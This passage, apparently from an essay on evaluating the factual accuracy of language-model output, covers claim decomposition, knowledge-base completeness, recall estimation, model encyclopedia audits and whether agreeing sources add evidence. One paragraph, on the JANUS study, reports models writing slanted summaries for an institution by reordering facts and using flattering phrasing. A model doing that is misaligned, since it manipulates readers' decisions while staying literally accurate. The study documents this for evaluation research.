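| One claim for each event, plus "Curie won a prize in 1904" | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The last row shows how one mistake can count twice if the extractor repeats it. None of these divisions is the correct one. Metropolitansky and Larson note that the search for ever smaller claims "lacks a clear endpoint". For example, a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York eventually yields "California exists". They therefore left claim size out of their tests.

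In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how the method of division affected scores for the model-written biographies from the FActScore study. Two existing methods drew an average of 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography, and their own drew 43.5. The overall score varied much less than the number of claims. The methods with the fewest and the most claims both gave 33.0%, and no method that prompted a language model gave more than 35.3%. Finer division apparently multiplied true and false claims at about the same rate, so its effect, which can be large in a single sentence, mostly cancelled out over thousands of biographies.

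A bad extractor did change the results. One method split sentences with a grammatical parser, and about 14% of its claims did not follow from the original text. For example, it extracted "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees. Its overall score was 24.1%, because the extractor's mistakes were counted against the models. GPT-4 ranked first of twelve models under every prompted method, but third under the parser, behind ChatGPT and a version of Alpaca. Scores from different extractors are therefore not comparable, even when the texts and the verifier are the same.

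Later researchers have tried to make the unit less arbitrary. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates a core fact from its qualifiers and counts each as one unit. The sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" has three units, so a wrong year loses one point out of three instead of the whole claim. On 157 biographies, this method's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. But the human scores were also calculated from small atomic facts, which favours methods that count small units, so the comparison can't show that small units are right. The three methods that Liu and colleagues compared still extracted widely different numbers of claims from the same 200 long answers, between 5,198 and 10,686.

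*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) instead scores claims by importance, so that a trivial truth can't make up for a serious error. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an extractor partly by rewarding it when a particular verifier then reached the right verdict. It produced 8.14 claims per text on average, compared with 22.92 for FActScore and 1.66 for an earlier trained extractor, and led to more accurate verdicts than either. Verdict accuracy is thus a practical basis for choosing the size of a claim, but the best size may be different for another verifier.

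Checking a claim whole sometimes works better than splitting it. In *TriQua*, Liu and colleagues gave models short claims along with the relevant evidence, and a verifier that judged each claim whole did slightly better than any method that split it first. In *CREDENCE* (2026), however, splitting raised accuracy on all five test sets, by 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, where most claims are already simple, and by 25.8 on a set of complex scientific claims. The verifiers probably explain much of the difference, since *CREDENCE* used a model with 8 billion parameters and the main model in *TriQua* has 397 billion. A stronger model can check several conditions at once, so it benefits less from having them separated.

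Splitting a claim into parts also adds chances for error. Many systems accept the original claim only if every part passes. If a verifier correctly accepts 95% of true parts, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a true claim with eight parts only $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of the time.

### Whether true claims make a true text

All of these methods rely on the idea that a text is accurate if all its claims are. For that to hold, the division must preserve truth. If a sentence $S$ becomes the claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$, then $S$ must entail each claim, and the claims together must entail $S$:

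$$S \models c_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad c_1 \land \dots \land c_n \models S.$$

The first condition fails when an extractor turns "The minister said that unemployment had fallen" into "Unemployment had fallen". According to *CREDENCE*, FActScore-style splitting often weakens such qualifiers, which show who said something or how certain it is. The second condition fails when "The firm cut wages before the strike" becomes "The firm cut wages" and "There was a strike". Both claims would still be true if the strike had come first.

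Kekatos and colleagues surveyed 121 works and found no criterion for when splitting a text into claims preserves its truth. They caution that their search was not exhaustive, so one may exist elsewhere. They suggest stating a criterion in natural logic, a system for drawing inferences directly from ordinary sentences, and testing existing claim extractors against that criterion. Huang's *DecMetrics* includes a completeness score for how well the claims together cover the original text, but a trained model estimates the score, so a high one does not guarantee full coverage.

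*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) shows how badly the second condition can fail. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A second version puts the evening with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Every event in this version is real, but the new order shifts the blame to Amy.

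The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with its source text. A language model broke each summary into events, and a program shuffled the events. The model then wrote them as a smooth story in the new order, adding each event as the next thing to happen. The texts have four levels of difficulty, set by the share of event pairs whose order is reversed. For example, five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours reverses 10%, which falls in the hardest level. The easiest level reverses 80% to 90%. Two people examined a sample of 200 misleading texts and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the overall meaning.

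Zheng and colleagues measured how often a verifier scored a faithful summary above a misleading one, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore got 50.45, about the same as chance. The best existing method, in which GPT-4o mini read the whole text at once, averaged 64.23 and got 58.57 at the hardest level. The models tested were small ones from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better at whole-text checking. A stronger model would not fix FActScore, because even a perfect verifier gives two texts the same score if it is given the same separate claims from each.

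The proposed remedy, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well. It sorts the claims into events and descriptions, verifies each one and compares the order of the supported events in the text with their order in the source. The score is

$$\alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D,$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the supported shares of events and descriptions, $S_{EO}$ is the share of event pairs in the right order, and $\alpha$ is the proportion of claims that are events. A text with eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but with 30% of the event pairs reversed, scores $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76$. FActScore would give it 1. On MontageLie, though, DoveScore reached only 65.25, barely better than GPT-4o mini reading the whole text.

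MontageLie is slightly less direct evidence than it seems against the idea that true claims make a true text. A story that puts the violence after the evening with John gives a false order of events, which an extractor could turn into a claim for the verifier to refute. Before splitting a sentence, Magomere and colleagues' extractor lists the relations of time, cause and attribution that the claims must keep. They did not test it on MontageLie, but better extraction could in principle catch this kind of deception.

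### What readers infer

A text can mislead without saying anything false, and better extraction can't catch this. In an old story, a ship's mate writes in the log, "The captain was sober today." The sentence is true, but readers conclude that the captain is usually drunk. The philosopher Paul Grice called such an inference an implicature. It isn't part of the sentence's literal meaning, because the mate could add "as he is every day" without contradiction. Kekatos and colleagues, following Chan and colleagues, draw the same distinction between what an argument's sentences mean, which determines whether it is sound, and what readers take from them, which determines whether it misleads. Dividing a text into claims could therefore preserve truth perfectly but lose the implicature that misleads readers.

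Language models write slanted texts from accurate claims when prompted to serve an institution's goal. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested this with 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to invest in a financial product. Each scenario supplied three facts in favour and three against. Models summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once for an institution that wanted, for example, more customers. In the institution's version, all 12 model configurations moved favourable facts earlier and described the facts in more flattering terms, for instance by calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900", but they hardly ever dropped unfavourable facts. Both summaries would pass a check of each claim against the six facts.

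A text can also mislead by leaving things out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, found that adding the missing background or condition was often enough to prevent the wrong inference. To add it, a checker first has to notice that it is missing. In *RCMN* (2026), models that saw only a claim and its context could often predict how readers would interpret it, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on information the message had left out.

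A checker can write down a conclusion that readers would infer from a text, such as "The captain is usually drunk", and check it as a separate claim. This works when nearly every reader would draw the same conclusion, but often they wouldn't, and the text doesn't list the conclusions people will draw. With a complete record of the facts, a checker could determine whether each inferred claim is true, but would still have to decide which ones to write down.

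## Why no database of facts is complete, and what a missing entry means

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that no record of the facts is complete. This is true, if only because no finite database could hold every product of two whole numbers. But a fact-checker needs only a record that covers the kind of claim in question, and a rule for what to conclude when the claim isn't in it.

### Completeness and recall

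Researchers call a database of facts a knowledge base. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a finite set of positive statements. Each statement has a subject, a predicate and an object, as in "Marie Curie, won award, Nobel Prize in Physics". Wikidata, which volunteers edit, contains more than a billion such statements.

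To define what is missing, they compare a knowledge base $K$ with an imaginary ideal one, $K^i$, which contains every true statement about its domain. A selection $\sigma$ picks out one kind of statement, for example all those about Curie's awards. $K$ is complete for that selection if $\sigma(K) = \sigma(K^i)$. Otherwise its recall measures how far it falls short:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\sigma(K)|}{|\sigma(K^i)|}.$$

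In one example, a small knowledge base lists two of the 37 awards Marie Curie received. Its recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5.4%, and the 35 missing awards include her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The same knowledge base is complete for her place of birth, because it lists the only one she had. A single recall figure for the whole database would not show this difference.

### Why entries are missing

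Most gaps have ordinary causes. People and programs fill knowledge bases from books, articles and websites that are themselves incomplete. Some good sources exist only in print, or on web pages that no other page links to. Extraction software also misses statements in the text it reads. According to Razniewski and colleagues, the best programs of the time found only 75% of the relations in a standard test set. Editors lack the time to add every fact, especially about obscure subjects.

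Better software and more editors would shrink these gaps, but they could not supply every true negative statement. Curie did not discover uranium or win an Oscar, and the list of such statements is endless, so knowledge bases record hardly any of them. A checker therefore seldom finds an entry that denies a false claim, and usually has to refute the claim with a positive entry that can't be true at the same time. For example, the library record of Kalai's dissertation gives the year 2001, which refutes 2002 because a dissertation has only one year of completion. But a record of one award doesn't contradict a claim about another, so even a large knowledge base may contain nothing that contradicts an invented award.

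For some relations, nobody could complete the list even in principle. Playing the violin was clearly one of Albert Einstein's hobbies, but Razniewski and colleagues ask whether going for a walk or eating chocolate would also count. No further research into Einstein's life could answer that, because the doubt is about what "hobby" means. The ideal set $\sigma(K^i)$ is then undefined, and so is recall, which is calculated by dividing by the size of that set. Counting a country's islands has the same problem until someone sets a minimum size for an island.

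A stricter definition, such as counting only hobbies pursued in a registered association, would make a complete list possible, but it would probably leave out most of what people mean by hobbies. Language models' statements aren't limited to such definitions. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected statements from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini about 2.9 million subjects. About 24,000 of these statements were about hobbies, a property they did not find in Wikidata.

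The claim "Einstein played the violin" can be checked even if no complete list of his hobbies could exist, because a letter or a photograph can support it. An incomplete record becomes a problem only when a checker looks for a claim and doesn't find it.

### Closed world and open world

Database designers have two standard rules for a missing entry. A statement that is not in the knowledge base is false under the closed-world reading, while its truth is unknown under the open-world reading.

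The small knowledge base about Curie lists only Polish citizenship. A program that uses the closed-world reading correctly answers no when asked whether Curie was Australian. It also wrongly answers no when asked whether she was French, because that citizenship is missing. The open-world reading avoids this mistake, but a program that applies it strictly can never answer no. It cannot even list the Nobel laureates who were not American, since a record of American citizenship might be missing for any of them.

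Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, looked up 1,000 of the people, places, works and other entities in a knowledge base built from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Wikidata had no entry for 36.8% of them. Human checkers searched the web for these missing entities and confirmed that 90.5% were real. A verifier that followed the closed-world reading, treating absence from Wikidata as proof of non-existence, would have wrongly rejected about a third of the 1,000 entities.

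A checker can apply the closed-world reading to some parts of a knowledge base and the open-world reading to the rest. A list of the members of the United Nations can be complete, because a state joins by a formal decision that the organisation publishes. "Scotland is a member of the United Nations" is therefore false if Scotland is not on the current list. Some lists are explicitly marked as complete, such as some cast lists in the film database IMDb. A reliable total can also show that a list is complete. If the Nobel Prize in Physics has had 218 winners, and a knowledge base correctly lists 218 different ones, its list is complete.

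When nobody has confirmed that a list is complete, software can estimate whether it is from signs such as how well known the subject is, or whether the entry has stopped changing in recent editions. Razniewski and colleagues describe a program that learned to combine these signs and was tested on ten relations. Its F1 score, which drops when the program misses complete lists or wrongly labels lists complete, was between 90% and 100% for nine of them. The exception was marriage, because it was hard to predict whether the knowledge base had left out another spouse.

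### How much a missing entry counts

The closed-world and open-world readings are the two ends of a scale. Suppose that, before looking, a checker thinks a claim has probability $p$ of being true. The knowledge base contains a share $r$ of the true claims of this kind, which is its recall, and no false ones. A true claim is then missing with probability $1-r$, and a false claim is always missing. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a missing claim is true:

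$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{absent}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}.$$

| Recall | Probability that a missing claim is true, if $p = 0.9$ | The same, if $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The formula returns $p$ when recall is zero, so a missing entry is no evidence, and it returns zero when recall is one, which is the closed-world reading. If a claim with a prior probability of 0.9 is missing from the database, it is more likely false than true only if recall is above 8/9, or about 89%.

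We can apply the formula to the two FActScore verdicts about missing mentions, one of a film credit and one of a charitable donation. Wikipedia's page on a film usually names the main actors, so recall for a substantial role might be near 0.99, and a missing credit would lower a prior of 0.9 to 0.08. Recall for an actor's donations might be 0.2 or less, so the missing mention of Kang Ji-hwan's donation should have lowered the same prior only to about 0.88.

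Choosing $r$ is the hard part, because it has to be the recall for claims like the one being checked. Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry and a minor medal are both awards, but a model is far more likely to mention the Nobel Prize, and a knowledge base is far more likely to contain it. Recall is therefore probably higher for the true claims a model makes than for all true claims. A missing entry would then be stronger evidence against a claim than the database's average recall suggests.

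### Estimating recall from two lists

To calculate recall directly, a checker would have to know how many true statements there are, including the missing ones. Biologists face the same difficulty when they count the fish in a pond. They catch some, mark them, return them and catch a second batch the next day. If 40% of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

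Two lists of facts can play the part of the two catches. Suppose one list of a town's listed buildings has 60 entries, another has 50, and 30 buildings are on both. The first list contains 30 of the 50 buildings on the second, or 60%. If that is also its share of all the listed buildings, the total is

$$\hat N = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100.$$

Recall is then about 60% for the first list and 50% for the second. Together they include 80 different buildings, so about 20 are on neither list.

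The estimate assumes that both lists are correct, that they cover the same period and that nobody has counted one building under two names. Above all, it assumes that a building on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. Real lists usually break this last assumption, because well-known buildings are more likely to appear on both. Suppose there are 156 buildings, 36 famous and 120 obscure. Each list has 30 of the famous ones, and its other entries are obscure. Even if the compilers chose independently within each group, the lists would share about 25 famous buildings and 5 obscure ones. The overlap is again 30 and the estimate again 100, which is 56 too few. The estimate would also be too low if both lists were copied from the same source. If the lists specialise in different things, they overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

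Razniewski and colleagues also warn that both samples have to come from the world, because two samples from the same knowledge base only estimate the size of that knowledge base. One method for Wikidata treats each edit as a fresh observation, assuming that the editor has just found something in the world and recorded it. If most of the entities in a batch of edits appear only once, many others are probably still missing. This method converged on the true number for five of the eight classes tested. More test cases are hard to find because each requires a class whose true size is already known.

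### An encyclopedia written from memory

Most tests of a model's knowledge use questions whose answers the examiner already has, so they miss claims for which no reference exists. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tried to include such claims by letting a model choose its own subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote an encyclopedia article about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, from memory, without a search engine, and marked the terms to link. Software removed duplicates and general words such as "engineer", and the model wrote an article on each remaining subject, then on the subjects linked from those. After six rounds it had written about a million articles. A DeepSeek model and a Llama model each wrote about 120,000 from the same starting point.

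The three models' lists of subjects soon diverged. When Saeed and Razniewski compared 120,000 subjects from each model, only 7.3% of the combined subjects were on all three lists. Any two lists shared between 15% and 17% of their combined subjects, or about 33,000. The overlap formula would put the total number of possible subjects at under half a million, yet GPT-5-mini alone went on to write about twice that many articles. Some of its subjects may be invented, but the estimate would probably be too low anyway, because the lists started at the same place and are all weighted towards famous subjects.

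To check the articles, a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and marked each claim as supported, refuted or insufficient. The evidence was the Wikipedia article on the same subject or, for subjects that Wikipedia lacks, a set of web pages ranked by quality, with 133 sites scored individually. The program blocked Wikipedia from the web evidence, along with social media, shops and an AI answer engine. In both cases it searched only for the subject's name, so that the text of the article being checked could not influence which evidence it found. The drawback is that a claim can count as insufficient even when another Wikipedia page supports it, as happened with Zamfir Arbore and *Românul*.

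In *LLMPEDIA*, a second paper that presents the encyclopedia as a website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) checked a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles against Wikipedia. Wikipedia had a page for 56.7% of the subjects. For those subjects, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and did not have enough information to settle 30.5%. Saeed and Razniewski compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels and with FActScore, and report that some error remains.

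A change in how the verifier treats omissions could shift these figures substantially. An earlier version of *LLMpedia*, with the same models for writing and checking, reported 74.7% supported, 9.8% refuted and 15.5% insufficient. The later audit has about an eighth as many refuted claims and twice as many insufficient ones. The samples were not identical, so some of the change may come from the articles. But the same pattern would appear if the verifier treated fewer omissions as contradictions, as GPT-5.4 did when Valjakka and colleagues changed its prompt.

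### What accuracy the verdicts allow

Leaving verifier error aside, the three rates put limits on the model's true accuracy. Every supported claim is true and every refuted claim is false. At worst, all the insufficient claims are false, and at best they are all true. If $S$, $F$ and $U$ are the shares of supported, refuted and insufficient claims, and $A$ is the share that is actually true, then

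$$S \le A \le S + U = 1 - F.$$

For the random sample, accuracy is therefore somewhere between about 68% and 99%.

| GPT-5-mini's articles | Share with evidence | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient | Limits on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link from Vannevar Bush | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 94–98% |
| Three links away | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 80–99% |
| Six links away | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 56–99% |
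| Random sample | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 68–99% |
| Not in Wikipedia, checked on the web | 71.8% | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% | 58–99% |

These limits cover only subjects for which the program found evidence. An estimate for the whole encyclopedia can assume that the web results hold for all the subjects Wikipedia lacks, and count every claim without evidence as unsettled. The lower limit then falls to about 57%, while the upper limit stays near 99%.

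The model's score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, is more than 21 points above 68.4%, but the two figures measure different things. An MMLU score is the share of answers that are correct, while 68.4% is the share of the articles' claims that could be confirmed using Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski take the gap as a sign that such tests make a model look more accurate than it is by asking only about well-covered subjects. That may be true, but the gap doesn't establish it, because the articles' true accuracy could be above the MMLU score.

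The table also doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes as it moves away from its starting point. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that it doesn't, because the refuted share never exceeds 2%, and that it only makes more claims that nobody can look up. But thinner evidence should also contradict a smaller share of the false claims. If Wikipedia contradicted half of the false claims one link away and a tenth of them six links away, refuted rates of 2% and 1% would mean that 4% and 10% of claims were false. In their abstract, Saeed and Razniewski are more careful and allow that the unsettled claims may be either obscure knowledge or plausible invention.

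Precision in the same audit, the share of settled claims that the evidence supports, looks much more favourable at 97.1%. (The overall rates would give $68.4/69.6 \approx 98.3\%$. The reported figure is lower because it averages the precision of each article, so an article with two settled claims counts as much as one with ten.) Precision can be read as the model's accuracy only if the unsettled claims are true as often as the settled ones. For that to hold, Wikipedia would have to contradict about 70% of the model's false claims, the same as the share of the model's true claims that it supports.

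This is unlikely, because knowledge bases and encyclopedias rarely record what is not true. A person's Wikipedia page contradicts a wrong birth year, but it doesn't contradict an invented honorary degree, because it doesn't list the degrees the person never received. If Wikipedia contradicts only one false claim in ten, then the 1.2% of claims it refutes imply that about 12% are false, and accuracy is 88%. If it contradicts about one in 26, all the claims with insufficient evidence are false, and accuracy is at its lower limit of 68%. Kalai and colleagues' result suggests that errors are more common among rare facts, which are the ones most often missing from Wikipedia.

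Further searching can narrow the range. Wikipedia supported four claims in GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left six unsettled. The web pages then supported five of those six. Saeed and Razniewski chose this article as a demonstration, so it may be unusually favourable. In Wang and colleagues' data, manual searches confirmed 56% of the unsettled claims. If the same share of LLMpedia's unsettled claims were true, the lower limit for the random sample would rise from 68% to about 86%.

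### The GPTKB audits

GPTKB, a series of knowledge bases from the same research group, allows a comparison between models. The models produced short statements, each with a subject, predicate and object, instead of whole articles. The auditors called a statement true if web sources directly supported it, plausible if it fitted the sources without direct support, and false if the sources contradicted it. Some audits also used the label "implausible" for statements that did not fit the sources.

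*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) audited statements from GPT-4.1. A year later, Hu and colleagues audited statements from GPT-5.1, and *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) added a version of that audit in which the verifier did not see a description of the statement's subject.

| Model | Who judged | Statements | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
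| GPT-4.1 | A language model | 1,000 | 75.5% | 5.0% | – | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | A language model | 1,000 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | People | 200 | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | A language model, without descriptions | 1,000 | 80.0% | 10.3% | 2.0% | 7.7% |

The lower limit on accuracy rose from 75.5% in the 2025 audit to 92.8% in the 2026 one, but most of that apparent rise depends on descriptions of the subjects, which the 2025 knowledge base lacked. Without them, the 2026 lower limit is 80.0%, less than five points above the 2025 one. The 2025 upper limit is 80.5%, so the two ranges of possible accuracy overlap slightly.

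A description tells the verifier whether "Munich" means the city or the 2005 film. Without it, the verifier may check a true statement about the film against pages about the city. Many of the 7.7% marked false are therefore probably the verifier's mistakes, and the 2025 audit probably contains similar ones. Descriptions also helped the program that built the second knowledge base distinguish between things with the same name. When Hu and colleagues identified entities by name alone, 365 counted as eurozone members. With descriptions, 30 did, while the real number is 21.

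The 2026 knowledge base is also smaller, with 38 million statements about 1.6 million entities, compared with 100 million statements about 6.1 million entities in 2025. If the larger one covered more obscure subjects, its claims were harder to get right and to check. The rise in accuracy therefore reflects a better model, clearer claims and possibly easier subjects, and the audits don't separate their effects.

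A model can also raise its accuracy by stating less. To choose a model, Hu and colleagues asked three for facts about the same 100 subjects and judged a sample of the answers by hand. The smallest, GPT-5-nano, gave a median of 8 statements per subject, of which 86.5% were true. GPT-5.1 gave a median of 47, of which 83.5% were true, so it produced more than five times as many true statements despite its lower accuracy.

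The GPT-5.1 audit left only about 5% of statements merely plausible, while LLMpedia's verifier could not settle 30.5% of GPT-5-mini's claims. The models and the form of the claims differ, but the GPTKB verifier also had more evidence available, because it was an agent that could search the web, while LLMpedia's had a single Wikipedia page for each subject. A high share of unsettled claims can therefore come from a narrow search as well as from a model that writes about things nobody has recorded.

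## What agreement among sources shows

A verifier that finds nothing about a claim in one place usually looks in others. Several pages that report the same thing seem better evidence than one, but how much better depends on where each page got its information. Agreement among sources corroborates a claim but doesn't make it true, and several sources can repeat a false claim for decades.

For about 30 years biologists agreed that human cells contain 48 chromosomes, the threadlike structures that carry the genes. Guesses before 1923 had ranged from 8 to 64, according to the magazine Distillations. Theophilus Painter then worked out a better way of counting, using dividing cells in human testis tissue, and arrived at 48. In *Painter karyotype*, Carr (2020) attributes the miscount to one pair of chromosomes with a constriction that made it look like two pairs joined end to end. Textbooks taught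 48 until Tjio and Levan (1956) reported 46 in *The Chromosome Number of Man*. Tjio had photographed well-spread chromosomes from embryonic lung cells in December 1955, and every unbroken cell had 46, according to NHGRI, the American genome institute.

A fact-checker in 1950 who looked up the number of human chromosomes in ten textbooks would have found 48 in all of them. The correct number is 46, and checking ten more textbooks would not have revealed the error.

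### Copies and independent sources

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and tries to check it by picturing a page of the timetable. He argues that the picture can't confirm the memory unless it can itself be tested. Otherwise, the check is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure it was right. A second copy of even an excellent newspaper adds no evidence, because it would contain the same story whether the story was true or false.

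Bayes' theorem puts numbers on this. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and each of three sources is four times likelier to report it if it is true. For example, each might report it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If the sources are independent, each report multiplies the odds by four:

$$1 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64.$$

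Odds of 64 to 1 equal a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. If two of the three sources copied the third, only one report counts, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%. A checker who mistakes the copies for independent reports will estimate the chance of error as 1 in 65 when it is 1 in 5.

Many sources copy some things and research others. Suppose the second and third sources each copy the first with probability $c$ and otherwise investigate for themselves, with the same 80% and 20% rates as before. Once the first source has reported the claim, each of the others multiplies the odds by

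$$\frac{c + 0.8(1-c)}{c + 0.2(1-c)}.$$

| Chance of copying, $c$ | What each further report multiplies the odds by | Final odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a one-in-four chance of copying cuts the final odds by more than two thirds.

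In this calculation, two newspapers reporting an election are independent if, given the actual result, a misprint in one doesn't make the same misprint in the other more likely. Careful newspapers nearly always print the same result because they get it right, whether or not they are independent. Agreement alone therefore can't show whether sources are independent.

Sources can also copy from each other in a circle. In February 2009 an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to the many first names listed in German Wikipedia's article on Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, who was about to become economics minister. Newspapers and news sites copied the list, and the tabloid *Bild* printed it on its front page. When Wikipedia's editors wanted evidence for the extra name, one of them cited a Spiegel Online article that had repeated it. The media blog BILDblog then published the hoaxer's account. For a short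 time, a checker could have found an encyclopedia, a tabloid and a news site in agreement, with a proper citation from one to another, even though the name came from one person's joke. The dates revealed the copying, because no source had the name before the Wikipedia edit.

### Whether a follower's opinion counts

Philosophers have argued about whether an opinion borrowed from someone else ever adds evidence. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it makes sense to side with the one who has more supporters. His main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as accurate as the guru, but a layperson who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the followers.

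Goldman's proof uses the same theorem. Let $X$ be the event that one expert believes a hypothesis $H$, and $Y$ the event that another does. Learning of both beliefs multiplies the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

The left fraction is the evidence from the first expert, and the right fraction is what the second expert adds. If the second expert blindly follows the first, the two agree whether or not $H$ is true, so both probabilities in the right fraction are 1, and the fraction equals 1.

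Even a follower who adopts the guru's opinions only 40% of the time adds no evidence, provided that the rate is the same for true opinions and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second opinion counts only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right than when the expert is wrong.

Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can be partly independent of the first's. The second expert may reach the conclusion separately, as when two people see the same event from different places or run different experiments. Or they may start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first missed, and agree only after answering them. Scientists often check each other's work this way, so a layperson can reasonably presume that their opinions are partly independent. But Goldman warns against letting a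 modest majority settle a dispute, because the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, relate Goldman's example that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument does not always hold. A person who is a poor judge of a subject can still be a good judge of who knows about it. In an example that Alves and Posselt take from Coady, sensible people who know a local meteorologist's record repeat the forecast without understanding the weather. Their agreement is some evidence for the forecast, because it is evidence that the meteorologist is reliable. Coady objects that Goldman's calculation treats the meteorologist's reliability as fixed, although a layperson who learns that others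 trust the meteorologist should revise their estimate of it.

A source that only repeats others can still add evidence if it repeats reliable sources more often than unreliable ones. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be skilled or a guesser. Skilled forecasters are right 90% of the time, and guessers are right half the time. If rain had an even chance beforehand, a forecast of rain raises it to 70%. A neighbour who knows nothing about the weather always repeats skilled forecasters but repeats guessers only half the time. If the neighbour repeats this forecast, the chance that the forecaster is skilled rises from one half to two thirds, and the chance of rain rises to about 77%. If the neighbour repeated every forecaster, the chance of rain would stay at 70%.

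Coady is therefore right that someone who simply defers can add evidence, but Goldman's formula gives the same result if its probabilities describe what the layperson knows. The neighbour is more likely to repeat a correct forecast than a wrong one, because skilled forecasters are right more often, so the fraction on the right-hand side is above 1. However many good judges of forecasters repeat the forecast, they can at most prove that the forecaster is skilled. Skilled forecasters are right 90% of the time, so the layperson's confidence in the forecast shouldn't rise above 90%. Similarly, if a website's editors choose carefully which encyclopedia to copy, their choice gives readers more reason to trust the encyclopedia, but it can't catch the encyclopedia's mistakes.

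Coady extends the argument to rumours. People prefer not to look gullible, so they tend to pass on only the rumours they find plausible, and a rumour that has spread widely has been found plausible by many people. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, accepts the argument about judges of experts but rejects this one. What a group finds plausible depends on what it already believes, and a group with false beliefs will filter out the truth. The story that Jews murdered Christian children spread in medieval Europe because it fitted people's prejudices, so its spread was no evidence for it. Alexandra allows that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so as they circulate. Coworkers have a stake in the truth, some have relevant information, and everyone knows who is unreliable. Few of these conditions hold for claims that circulate among strangers online.

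Lackey's more radical objection, published in 2013, is that nobody needs a principle about dependent opinions at all. Barnett explains it in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam taken by Anna, Beth and Chad, who are supposed to be equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer and Beth gives the opposite one, which Chad copies. Lackey argues that if Chad checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable, his agreement is worth something, much as in Coady's example. If he would have copied anything, he was not thinking rationally and was never Beth's equal. That is enough to explain why his answer is worthless, without counting independent opinions.

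Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and equally accurate. Dawn can tell a chick's sex from how it moves its head, and millions of other people can tell from how it walks. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn judges one chick female, and the millions judge it male. If the number of people mattered even when their opinions weren't independent, the chick would almost certainly be male. But one of the two methods has failed on this chick, and nothing suggests which, so the chance is about even. After one person has applied the walking method, everyone else's result is predictable. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if a person who knew the earlier ones could have predicted it with certainty.

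The millions in this case made the same mistake because they used the same method, not because they copied from one another. Biologists who counted chromosomes in similar tissue, prepared in similar ways, could each have looked through their own microscope and still miscounted the same constricted pair. Ruling out copying is therefore not enough to show that the sources are independent.

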